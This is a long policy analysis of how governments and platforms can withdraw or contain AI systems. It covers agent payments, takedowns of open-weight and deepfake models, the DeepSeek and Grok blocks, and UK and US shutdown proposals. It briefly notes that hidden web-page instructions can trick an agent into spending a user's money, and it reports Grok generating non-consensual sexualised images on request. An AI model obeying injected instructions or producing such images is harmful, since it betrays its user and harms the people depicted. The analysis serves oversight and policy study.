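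A thief with a stolen credential passes the same checks as its owner until somebody notices the theft. Sometimes an attacker does not have to steal a credential, because hidden instructions on a web page can trick a registered agent into spending its user's money with a valid token. Mastercard acknowledges that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent", and cites a finding that 78 per cent of financial institutions expect agents' purchases to increase fraud significantly.

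Stricter checks would catch more of this but would also block more honest customers. Forestell (2025), Visa's product chief, wrote in *From bot to buyer* that agents' purchases often trigger fraud systems because merchants built them to spot behaviour that doesn't look human. Even an accurate check can block many honest purchases when agents make a lot of them. Suppose agents make a million purchases a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and a check catches 90 per cent of the fraud while wrongly refusing 1 per cent of the rest. It would stop 900 fraudulent purchases and 9,990 honest ones, or about 11 honest purchases for each fraudulent one.

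A person whose agent's identifier is stolen could end up worse off than a shopper who is refused. Chan and colleagues worried that investigators who trusted identifiers too much would accuse innocent users, who might lack the money or expertise to show that the system was at fault. They wanted investigators to treat an identifier as one piece of evidence among several.

### Private power over lawful activity

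Payment companies already decide what many lawful businesses may sell. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that a site for adult performers banned content featuring human-like animals and blamed the way processors classified it. Payment companies have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* reported in 2023 that Stripe refused to serve sex workers while handling payments for AI platforms that exploited their images.

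Payments by AI agents could extend this power from what people sell to what their software does. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in payments between businesses is shifting to whoever decides what the software may do. If a few networks keep the lists of approved agents, a small developer they reject could lose most of its customers without breaking any law.

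A government may be tempted to use this power because calling a payment processor is quicker than getting a court order and leaves fewer documents to challenge. That speed is useful in an emergency. When the matter is less urgent, the Civitai case is a good argument for requiring a written order, a stated reason and a way to appeal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends marking a credential as suspended before retiring it permanently. Payment companies could treat a suspect agent the same way, so that a mistaken block lasts hours rather than months.

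Overusing payment cutoffs would also make them less effective. After nine months of negotiations, Civitai announced plans for software that would let anyone run their own version of the site, so that no payment processor or government could shut it down. If enough lawful businesses move to systems like that, dangerous businesses will be able to use them too.

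## Removing open-weight models after release

In February 2023 Meta tried to release a language model, LLaMA, only to researchers. It came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered it on 24 February to people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case.

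A week later, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and one asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page. Meta filed takedown requests, but people could still easily get the model through BitTorrent.

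Meta knew immediately which model had leaked and which websites to contact. But containment time ends only when somebody has verified that the harm has stopped, and verifying this would have meant searching private hard drives all over the world. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version of the model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

### The models that Civitai banned

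In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. This case provides better evidence of what happens to removed files, because researchers had counted many of the models beforehand. Most were small add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which adjusted a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, to depict a particular person. Many people used them to make sexual images of women who had not consented.

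In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. They also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding rarely downloaded ones, and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person. Of those, 96 per cent depicted women. At least one woman depicted by a model tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

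The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Only 14.5 per cent of the Celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had reason to avoid the tag. The download figures matter more for containment. The models averaged about 430 downloads each, so people had saved a great many copies before Civitai's ban. A few very popular models raise that average, and some people will have downloaded the same file twice.

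Civitai banned content depicting real people under pressure from payment companies and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. Like Israel's Unit 8200, users had enough warning to move their files. They had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and some shared software that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

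In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model" that didn't identify the person depicted. The reporter identified the models using a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, whose *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so up to one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months, and more may have survived elsewhere. The archivists ran a separate website where anyone could look up a deleted model and find links to its new copies.

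Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later, the models were still online, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer's journalists sent the company links to the models they had reviewed. It removed some but did not ban the most active uploaders, and its head of communications invited people to report any others.

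A year later, most of those uploaders still had accounts, although some or all of their models had gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* also found one user offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of politicians and other public figures. Hugging Face had no clear legal duty to remove such tools. Sharing the images was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools. Britain had passed one that had not yet taken effect. Interpretations of the company's own policy also differed. Hawkins and colleagues thought it prohibited all the models of real people they had found on the platform, while 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly prohibited them.

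*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) traced models through links shared on 4chan. Of the 1,451 models it found that were described as sexual, 98.7 per cent were on a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63 per cent of the models on that site at least once. The researchers collected only working links, so their sample cannot show what share of deleted models survives. Because this community relies so heavily on one archive, closing it would probably achieve more than deleting individual pages elsewhere, although other sites could replace it, as happened after police seized websites selling denial-of-service attacks.

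### What a takedown can reach

When a host deletes a model, the model's page disappears from the host's search results and the download link stops working. People who have just heard of the model and don't know where else to look may give up.

A host can also stop people from running a model on its own site. Hugging Face's Spaces feature lets visitors use a model in a web browser without downloading it, and Hugging Face can cut off that access by removing the Space. In June 2026, the research group AI Forensics tested nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a person, and seven produced an undressed version on request (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The group also set up its own Spaces and found that 73 per cent of visitors' requests were sexual. Many of those visitors presumably lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves, so removing hosted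 tools would affect them most.

In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had removed. She noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' safeguards but said it could not filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site. Six days later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce such images. Testing each tool takes much less work than checking every request, and Hugging Face could do it before a tool opens to the public.

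A takedown cannot remove copies from people's computers or stop people from sharing them through BitTorrent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which people download a model, alter it and upload the result for others to alter again. If a host deletes the original, the altered versions stay up on other pages until somebody finds them too.

### Forty copies online at any moment

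In a hypothetical case, users re-upload a removed file 20 times a day, and the site finds and deletes each copy after two days. The number of copies online settles at 20 × 2 = 40. If people download each copy five times a day, they save another 200 copies daily, or 6,000 in a 30-day month. The table shows the effect of faster removal.

| How long each copy lasts | Copies online at any moment | New downloads in 30 days |
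|---|---|---|
| Two days | 40 | 6,000 |
| Twelve hours | 10 | 1,500 |
| One hour | Fewer than 1 on average | 125 |

Faster removal makes the file much harder to find, and a casual visitor will often find nothing if copies stay online for only an hour. But suppose 10,000 people had saved the file before the site first removed it. After a month, there would be 10,125 saved copies if removal took an hour and 16,000 if it took two days. Even instant removal would leave the original 10,000, and everyone who has the file can keep using it or upload it again.

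The example also assumes that people upload at the same rate however quickly the site responds. The archivists' batch software suggests that uploaders could automate re-uploading. If a program maintained 40 links and replaced each copy an hour after it was deleted, about 39 links would work at any given time if copies lasted two days. Deleting copies after one hour would still leave about 20 working. The site would do better to ban the accounts behind the program and limit how much new accounts can upload.

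Banning users would have some effect, because a small group does much of the uploading. Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had posted 975 of the Celebrity models. But almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one each, so a site that banned only the most active uploaders would miss many of the rest.

If a site blocks a model before it appears online, the public can't download it there. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for making child sexual abuse images, and was removing only five to ten such models a month. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that sites concentrate on preventing publication. This works only if the site cooperates and recognises the file.

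### Recognising a copy

The simplest way to recognise a file is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. Civitai identifies its models this way, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hashes of the deleted models. With that list, Hugging Face could have checked new uploads automatically and blocked every exact copy, including those called "Test model".

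Hash matching fails as soon as anyone alters the file. Changing one number among billions produces a completely different hash, although the model behaves almost exactly as before. People often alter weights for innocent reasons, such as compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer. A host could instead check the weights themselves for close similarities. This would probably catch lightly altered copies, but it might also flag harmless models built from the same original.

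Someone who wants a banned LoRA may be able to train a replacement. Hawkins and colleagues found that this could take as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. The new file would not match anything on a list of banned models.

A host has to judge what a model does or what its maker designed it for. That is fairly easy for a tool that undresses people in photographs, but harder for one that helps with hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 that someone had altered and marketed for cyberattacks. Another altered version by the same person stayed up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

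Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into computer systems, but a person may remove a model's refusals for another reason. Security staff, for example, need models that will discuss attacks. Banning every model without refusals would block many legitimate users. If the company removed only models advertised for attacks, uploaders could keep theirs up by changing the description.

### Hardware as a partial brake

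Someone who has a large model's weights may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which means three eight-chip servers. Few people own such machines. A criminal group could rent them, but the cloud provider could then cut the group off. Hardware is a much smaller obstacle for image LoRAs, which can run on a single graphics card.

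The hardware obstacle also shrinks over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on its *Open-weight models* page in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less. Someone who cannot run today's largest open model at home may therefore be able to run an equally capable one next year.

People can also pay a company to run an open model for them, often at a low price. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on long simulated attacks on a computer network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for either of two Claude Opus models. People who use a hosted model are easier to stop than people who run one on their own machines, because the company can close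 their accounts.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed models. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, based on the score of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

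Estimates of how far open-weight models lag overall depend on the tests. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models towards public tests, intentionally or not, so the longer estimate may better reflect how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

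A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". AISI had seen two closed models make unusually large jumps in April and warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them.

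A government can keep an ability out of circulation by withdrawing a hosted model, but only for roughly as long as open models take to match it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If open models took six to seven months to match its hacking skills, they would do so between early December 2026 and early January 2027. After that, withdrawing Fable 5 would no longer keep those skills from criminals who could run the open model.

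Defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws, but the fixes also have to reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

### The case for openness

Some people choose open models because nobody can take them away. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its users had to accept a replacement, whereas a business with its own copy of a model can keep it for as long as it likes. AISI also points out that organisations can adapt open models to particular tasks, use them for safety research that requires access to the weights, and run them, including DeepSeek's, without sending data to the developer.

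Defenders also use open models, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2. If a government had somehow removed every copy of that model beforehand, the company would have lost that tool. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

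Papadatos seems right that publishing a dangerous ability helps the fastest users first, and those are often attackers. Delangue's argument is still strong for defenders who cannot get a hosted model to help them. Developers could offer approved defenders a hosted model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and could still withdraw it from criminals. But defenders would lose access whenever a government ordered a shutdown, as they did for two weeks in June.

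Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind an API, removed sexual images from its training data and filtered requests. The researchers know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of real people. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on data that included sexual images and then published its weights, and users could easily switch off its filter. Modified versions became effective tools for making such images.

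The two models differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the choice of training data mattered on its own. A determined user could also train the model further on sexual images. But Kamachee and colleagues argue that even imperfect obstacles reduce harm by adding time, cost or difficulty. The decisions of a few developers could have a large effect, since one family of open video models, Wan 2.x, accounted for 62 per cent of the sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues counted on Civitai and a site that archives it.

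The same approach would be harder to apply to hacking. An image model can be useful without having seen any sexual images, but a model that helps programmers fix security flaws has to understand those flaws. The developer may have to choose between publishing a model that attackers can also use and keeping the weights private.

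## Systems run by foreign or uncooperative developers: DeepSeek and Grok

Anthropic disagreed with the American order of June 2026 but obeyed it, because American courts could act against its staff and money. Other governments often face a developer that has no office or servers in their country and may deny that their law applies to it. Italy was in this position in January 2025, when the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek suddenly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world.

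### Three attempts to restrict DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's free app and website send users' conversations to the company's servers, and its privacy policy said it stored personal data in China. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and gave it 20 days to answer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority requested DeepSeek to provide information* (2025). DeepSeek replied within two days that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered an immediate limit on the company's use of Italians' data.

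In *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, Romano traces the order to a provision of the EU's data protection law that lets regulators restrict or ban the processing of personal data. For a hosted chatbot, such a ban amounts to a shutdown, because a server has to process a message to answer it. But only DeepSeek could carry out the order, and it had just rejected the regulator's authority.

DeepSeek's app was no longer available in Italy's phone app stores, but datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reports that the web version still worked and Italians were using it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, relied on this to show that European law did apply. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that the regulator also asked the Italian government to block the app.

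South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean law, and removed its app from Korean app stores on 15 February, on the regulator's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to other companies without proper consent. The company revised its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April, after 72 days.

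Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May either to stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China or to withdraw its app. It did neither. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform must review such a notice promptly and may become liable if it leaves illegal content up. But the notice is not an order, so the two American companies could decide whether to remove the app.

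| | What it restricted | Who had to carry it out | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's use of Italians' data | DeepSeek | The website when the regulator checked, and apps already installed |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | DeepSeek, which agreed | The website and apps already installed |
| Germany, June 2025 | Nothing until the stores decided | Apple and Google | The website and apps already installed, whatever the stores decided |

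DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January, and none of these measures affected them. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud on 29 January, and AWS began offering it the next day, the same day as the Italian order.

This still met a privacy regulator's aim, because the American copies did not send users' data to DeepSeek. A regulator that objected to the model's answers would have achieved much less. If R1 had been unusually good at helping people make weapons, for example, closing DeepSeek's website would have sent users to Azure, AWS or their own downloaded copies.

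### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in January 2026 also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photos that other people had posted. Many users replied to pictures of women by telling Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok's account then posted the edited pictures publicly in the same conversation.

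The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X, used an AI tool to help sort them, and scaled up the result. About 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children. That figure is less certain because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

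The group did not have users' prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of people who do not exist. The *New York Times* more cautiously estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. The two estimates cover different dates and use different definitions, but either would mean that Grok was producing such images on a very large scale.

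xAI ran Grok on its own servers and could presumably have switched off image editing within minutes. It imposed restrictions in stages instead. On 9 January it limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which left the separate Grok app and website open to everyone. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims, since it turned an abusive feature into a premium one. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also promised to block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal.

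The *Guardian* soon found that the separate app would still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them undressing, and that users could post the videos on X. In a larger test by Reuters, nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, telling it that the people had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Rival chatbots refused the same or similar requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images at the earlier rate.

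So the restrictions worked best where the public could see the images, and much less well in private. Some existing images also stayed online. On 15 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate could still open 29 per cent of the posts in its sample that appeared to sexualise children.

### The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X two notices and complained that X's replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised both governments better safeguards. The effect of the blocks is hard to judge because X was also under pressure from Britain, the EU and California when it announced its worldwide restrictions, four days after the first block.

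The blocks did not fully cut off access to Grok. The *Guardian* reported that Grok's account on X was still replying to users in Malaysia, and that one of its replies described the block as easy to bypass.

When someone types a web address, their phone or computer first looks up the number of the server that holds the site in a directory called the domain name system, or DNS. Most people use their internet provider's directory without knowing it. The provider can block a site by withholding its number, but anyone can get around the block by switching to a public directory in their phone's settings.

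A provider can instead refuse to carry traffic to the server's number. This is harder to avoid, but many websites share numbers through companies such as Cloudflare, so blocking one number may also block unrelated sites. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats both methods by sending the user's encrypted traffic to a server in another country, which relays it to the blocked site. The provider sees only a connection to the VPN.

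Grok posed a further difficulty because it was also part of X. Connections to X are encrypted, so an internet provider can see that someone is visiting X but not whether they are using Grok. The provider would have to block all of X to stop Grok there. The same would apply to any model that a company builds into a popular search engine or office program.

Brazil blocked all of X in August 2024, after the company closed its local office and ignored court orders to remove accounts. The Supreme Court threatened to fine people about $9,000 a day if they used a VPN to reach the site. In September, X began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which made the site available again to many Brazilians. X said this was unintentional. Internet providers could not block the new IP addresses without cutting off other sites, until Cloudflare agreed to separate X's traffic. By then the court had taken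 about $3 million from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business. X complied with the orders, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative, and the court lifted the block in October.

X could have survived without Brazil, and many of its users there could get round the block with a VPN. But most people do not bother with a VPN, and advertisers will not pay to reach users who have left. Even a block that some people evade can therefore hurt a company enough to make it negotiate. It will do much less to stop a small number of determined people, who are the main concern when a model is useful for hacking or making weapons.

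### Levers that do not need the developer

When a developer refuses to help, governments have several options, including blocking its website. Each option depends on a third party and has a fairly obvious workaround.

| Lever | Who has to act | How the developer or its users get round it |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple and Google | The website, apps already installed, a store account registered abroad, or an Android app from another source |
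| Internet providers | Each provider in the country | A VPN, another DNS directory, or a different product that contains the model |
| Local hosting | The data centre or cloud provider | Serving users from machines abroad |
| Local staff and assets | Police and courts | Closing the office and moving the money |
| Sanctions | Banks, suppliers and other companies | Front companies, or suppliers in countries that have not joined in |
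| Diplomacy | The developer's home government | That government protects the company |
| Market access | A regulator that can fine or exclude the developer | Giving up the market, or getting the home government to retaliate |

Apple and Google run the app stores on nearly every smartphone, so a government needs to persuade only two companies to remove an app, but they may be reluctant. In January 2026, three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok until X dealt with the images, but both companies kept the apps available.

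Police can search a developer's local office if it has one. On 3 February, French police searched X's Paris premises as part of an investigation that prosecutors had widened to include Grok, and Musk was summoned for questioning. Police could not have searched a DeepSeek office in the same way, because the company had no establishment in the EU. A developer that expects trouble has a reason not to keep a local office, and X closed its office in Brazil. Some governments therefore require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, who may have no access to the servers.

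Sanctions can work without the developer's agreement because they bind the companies it deals with. When the oil refiner Nayara was sanctioned, for example, it lost its Microsoft services. A sanctioned developer could lose much of its service if it depends on chips, cloud servers or payments from countries that enforce the sanctions, but a Chinese developer with Chinese suppliers would lose far less.

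Fines are slower. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut it off. The Commission can fine X up to 6 per cent. These are serious threats to a company that wants to stay in Europe, but both investigations began after most of the images in the two estimates had appeared. Ofcom also said that, because of how British law treated chatbots, it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, where reporters were still finding the problem.

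### Britain's refusal of a shutdown power

British politicians proposed more direct powers. In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. He worked on it with a campaign group, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed emergency powers over AI systems and data centres.

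Sobel's clause, printed in full in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials turned off an operator's site or systems for breaking the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

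The clause would also require data centres to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Sobel's clause is at least a partial exception, although it leaves the details to later regulations.

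On 11 September the UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a more pessimistic view, agreed, saying that a British switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Parliament could still pass the measure, but this is unlikely without the government's support.

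Before the refusal, the proposers had called the power a "vital safety net", according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones wanted the power used to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical national infrastructure. That does not require Britain to control what happens elsewhere. Sobel addressed systems abroad in a separate bill in September. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

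The two sides seem to have different dangers in mind. If an agent is attacking British hospitals from rented servers near London, a minister with Sobel's power could stop it, but only if someone had traced it there and it had not copied itself abroad. If the servers are in Virginia, the government is right, because the power would be useless. British hospitals might also rely on a foreign model that has begun giving dangerous instructions. Cutting off the hospitals' access to the model would protect their patients wherever it runs, even if people in other countries could still use it.

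The government appears to accept this last point. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers order organisations that provide essential services to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove them, on national security grounds. The supplier could be in another country, since the order would go to its British customer. Ministers would normally have to consult both the supplier and the customer first, but could skip this if consulting them would harm national security.

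This power is a sensible way to deal with an uncooperative foreign developer, because the developer does not have to do anything. But the customer has to know where it uses the model. A hospital may have bought a scheduling program from a company that sends requests to the model without telling the hospital. The power also does nothing about an attacker who is not the hospital's supplier.

The government's argument is therefore a reason to doubt how often Sobel's power would be useful, but not a reason for Britain to go without it. Most countries have powers for emergencies that they can only partly control. A better objection is that shutting down a whole data centre would cut off many innocent customers, and that ministers might act on a mistaken attribution. The High Court could award the operator compensation afterwards, but that would not reverse the harm done if a hospital lost access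 to its records for a day.

### Which governments have leverage

The United States has the most leverage over Western developers because it hosts them, as the Fable 5 order showed. China has similar power over DeepSeek's own service. Host governments also protect their companies. When the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking its rules on online platforms, the US government responded by barring a former EU commissioner and several campaigners from the country. The following month an American congresswoman threatened Britain with sanctions if it blocked X.

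The EU has few leading AI developers, but most companies want access to its market. It can demand changes to a product, and a company may find it easier to make them everywhere than to run a separate European version. This leverage depends on what the company stands to lose. DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it was not in the Italian market, so the threat of exclusion had little force. DeepSeek was more willing to negotiate later, and in January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after the company promised clearer warnings about its chatbot's errors. That process took months, which would be too slow in an emergency.

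South Korea shows that a smaller market can give a government enough leverage when the developer wants to return. Malaysia also obtained promises from X, although larger governments were pressing the company at the same time. A country with neither developers nor an attractive market can ask others for help and block a service for its own people, though imperfectly. Its best chance is to act with its neighbours or join a larger government's demands.

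Britain is somewhere in the middle. It has a respected AI Security Institute and a fairly large market, but it depends on American companies for the best models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). If developers can credibly threaten to leave, a government may hesitate to use its powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called on nations to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Such an agreement could give Britain influence over systems it cannot reach, but only if the countries that host the developers sign and enforce it.

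Dependence also means that others can switch off a system Britain wants to keep. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the order against Anthropic cut British users off without warning. Hosting the model in a British data centre would not have kept it available, because AWS withdrew Fable 5 from all its regions at once. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that an emergency power "only solves half the problem" while foreign companies can shut down services Britain relies on. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the cutoff in June showed that the risk is real.

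Open-weight models give countries a partial fallback, and many of the best are Chinese. In a paper described by the University of Surrey, Rogoyski and Woodward warn that this may not last. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its organisations' access to Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, their main supply and their fallback would both be subject to American pressure. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should refuse to follow such restrictions. Refusing would keep the fallback available, but Britain would then be using models that neither its government nor their developers could withdraw.

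## Arranging a shutdown in advance: voluntary agreements and the AI Kill Switch Act

Britain's government rejected a shutdown power partly because dangerous models may be built abroad. The US government has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, but it had no agreed procedure for withdrawing Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic has since made promises about future models, and two members of Congress have proposed a law that would let officials order a shutdown.

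### What US developers have agreed to

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, works through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers give CAISI their models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

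The agreements also allow CAISI to assess models after release, but the announcement mentions no procedure for withdrawing a model that does badly. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its published duties include testing, working on voluntary standards and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, but they do not include emergency response.

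President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 order. His executive order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. This part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

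The order therefore covers only models' hacking abilities, and only before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies had finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and who had access to it.

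Anthropic made four further commitments when it got Fable 5 back. Anthropic promised to:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

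The second promise would help most with a model already in use, because officials would hear of a problem sooner. But Anthropic did not promise to withdraw a model by any deadline. The commitments are also not entirely voluntary. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which lets Commerce reimpose them if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter does not specify which changes would qualify.

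### What an emergency plan would still need

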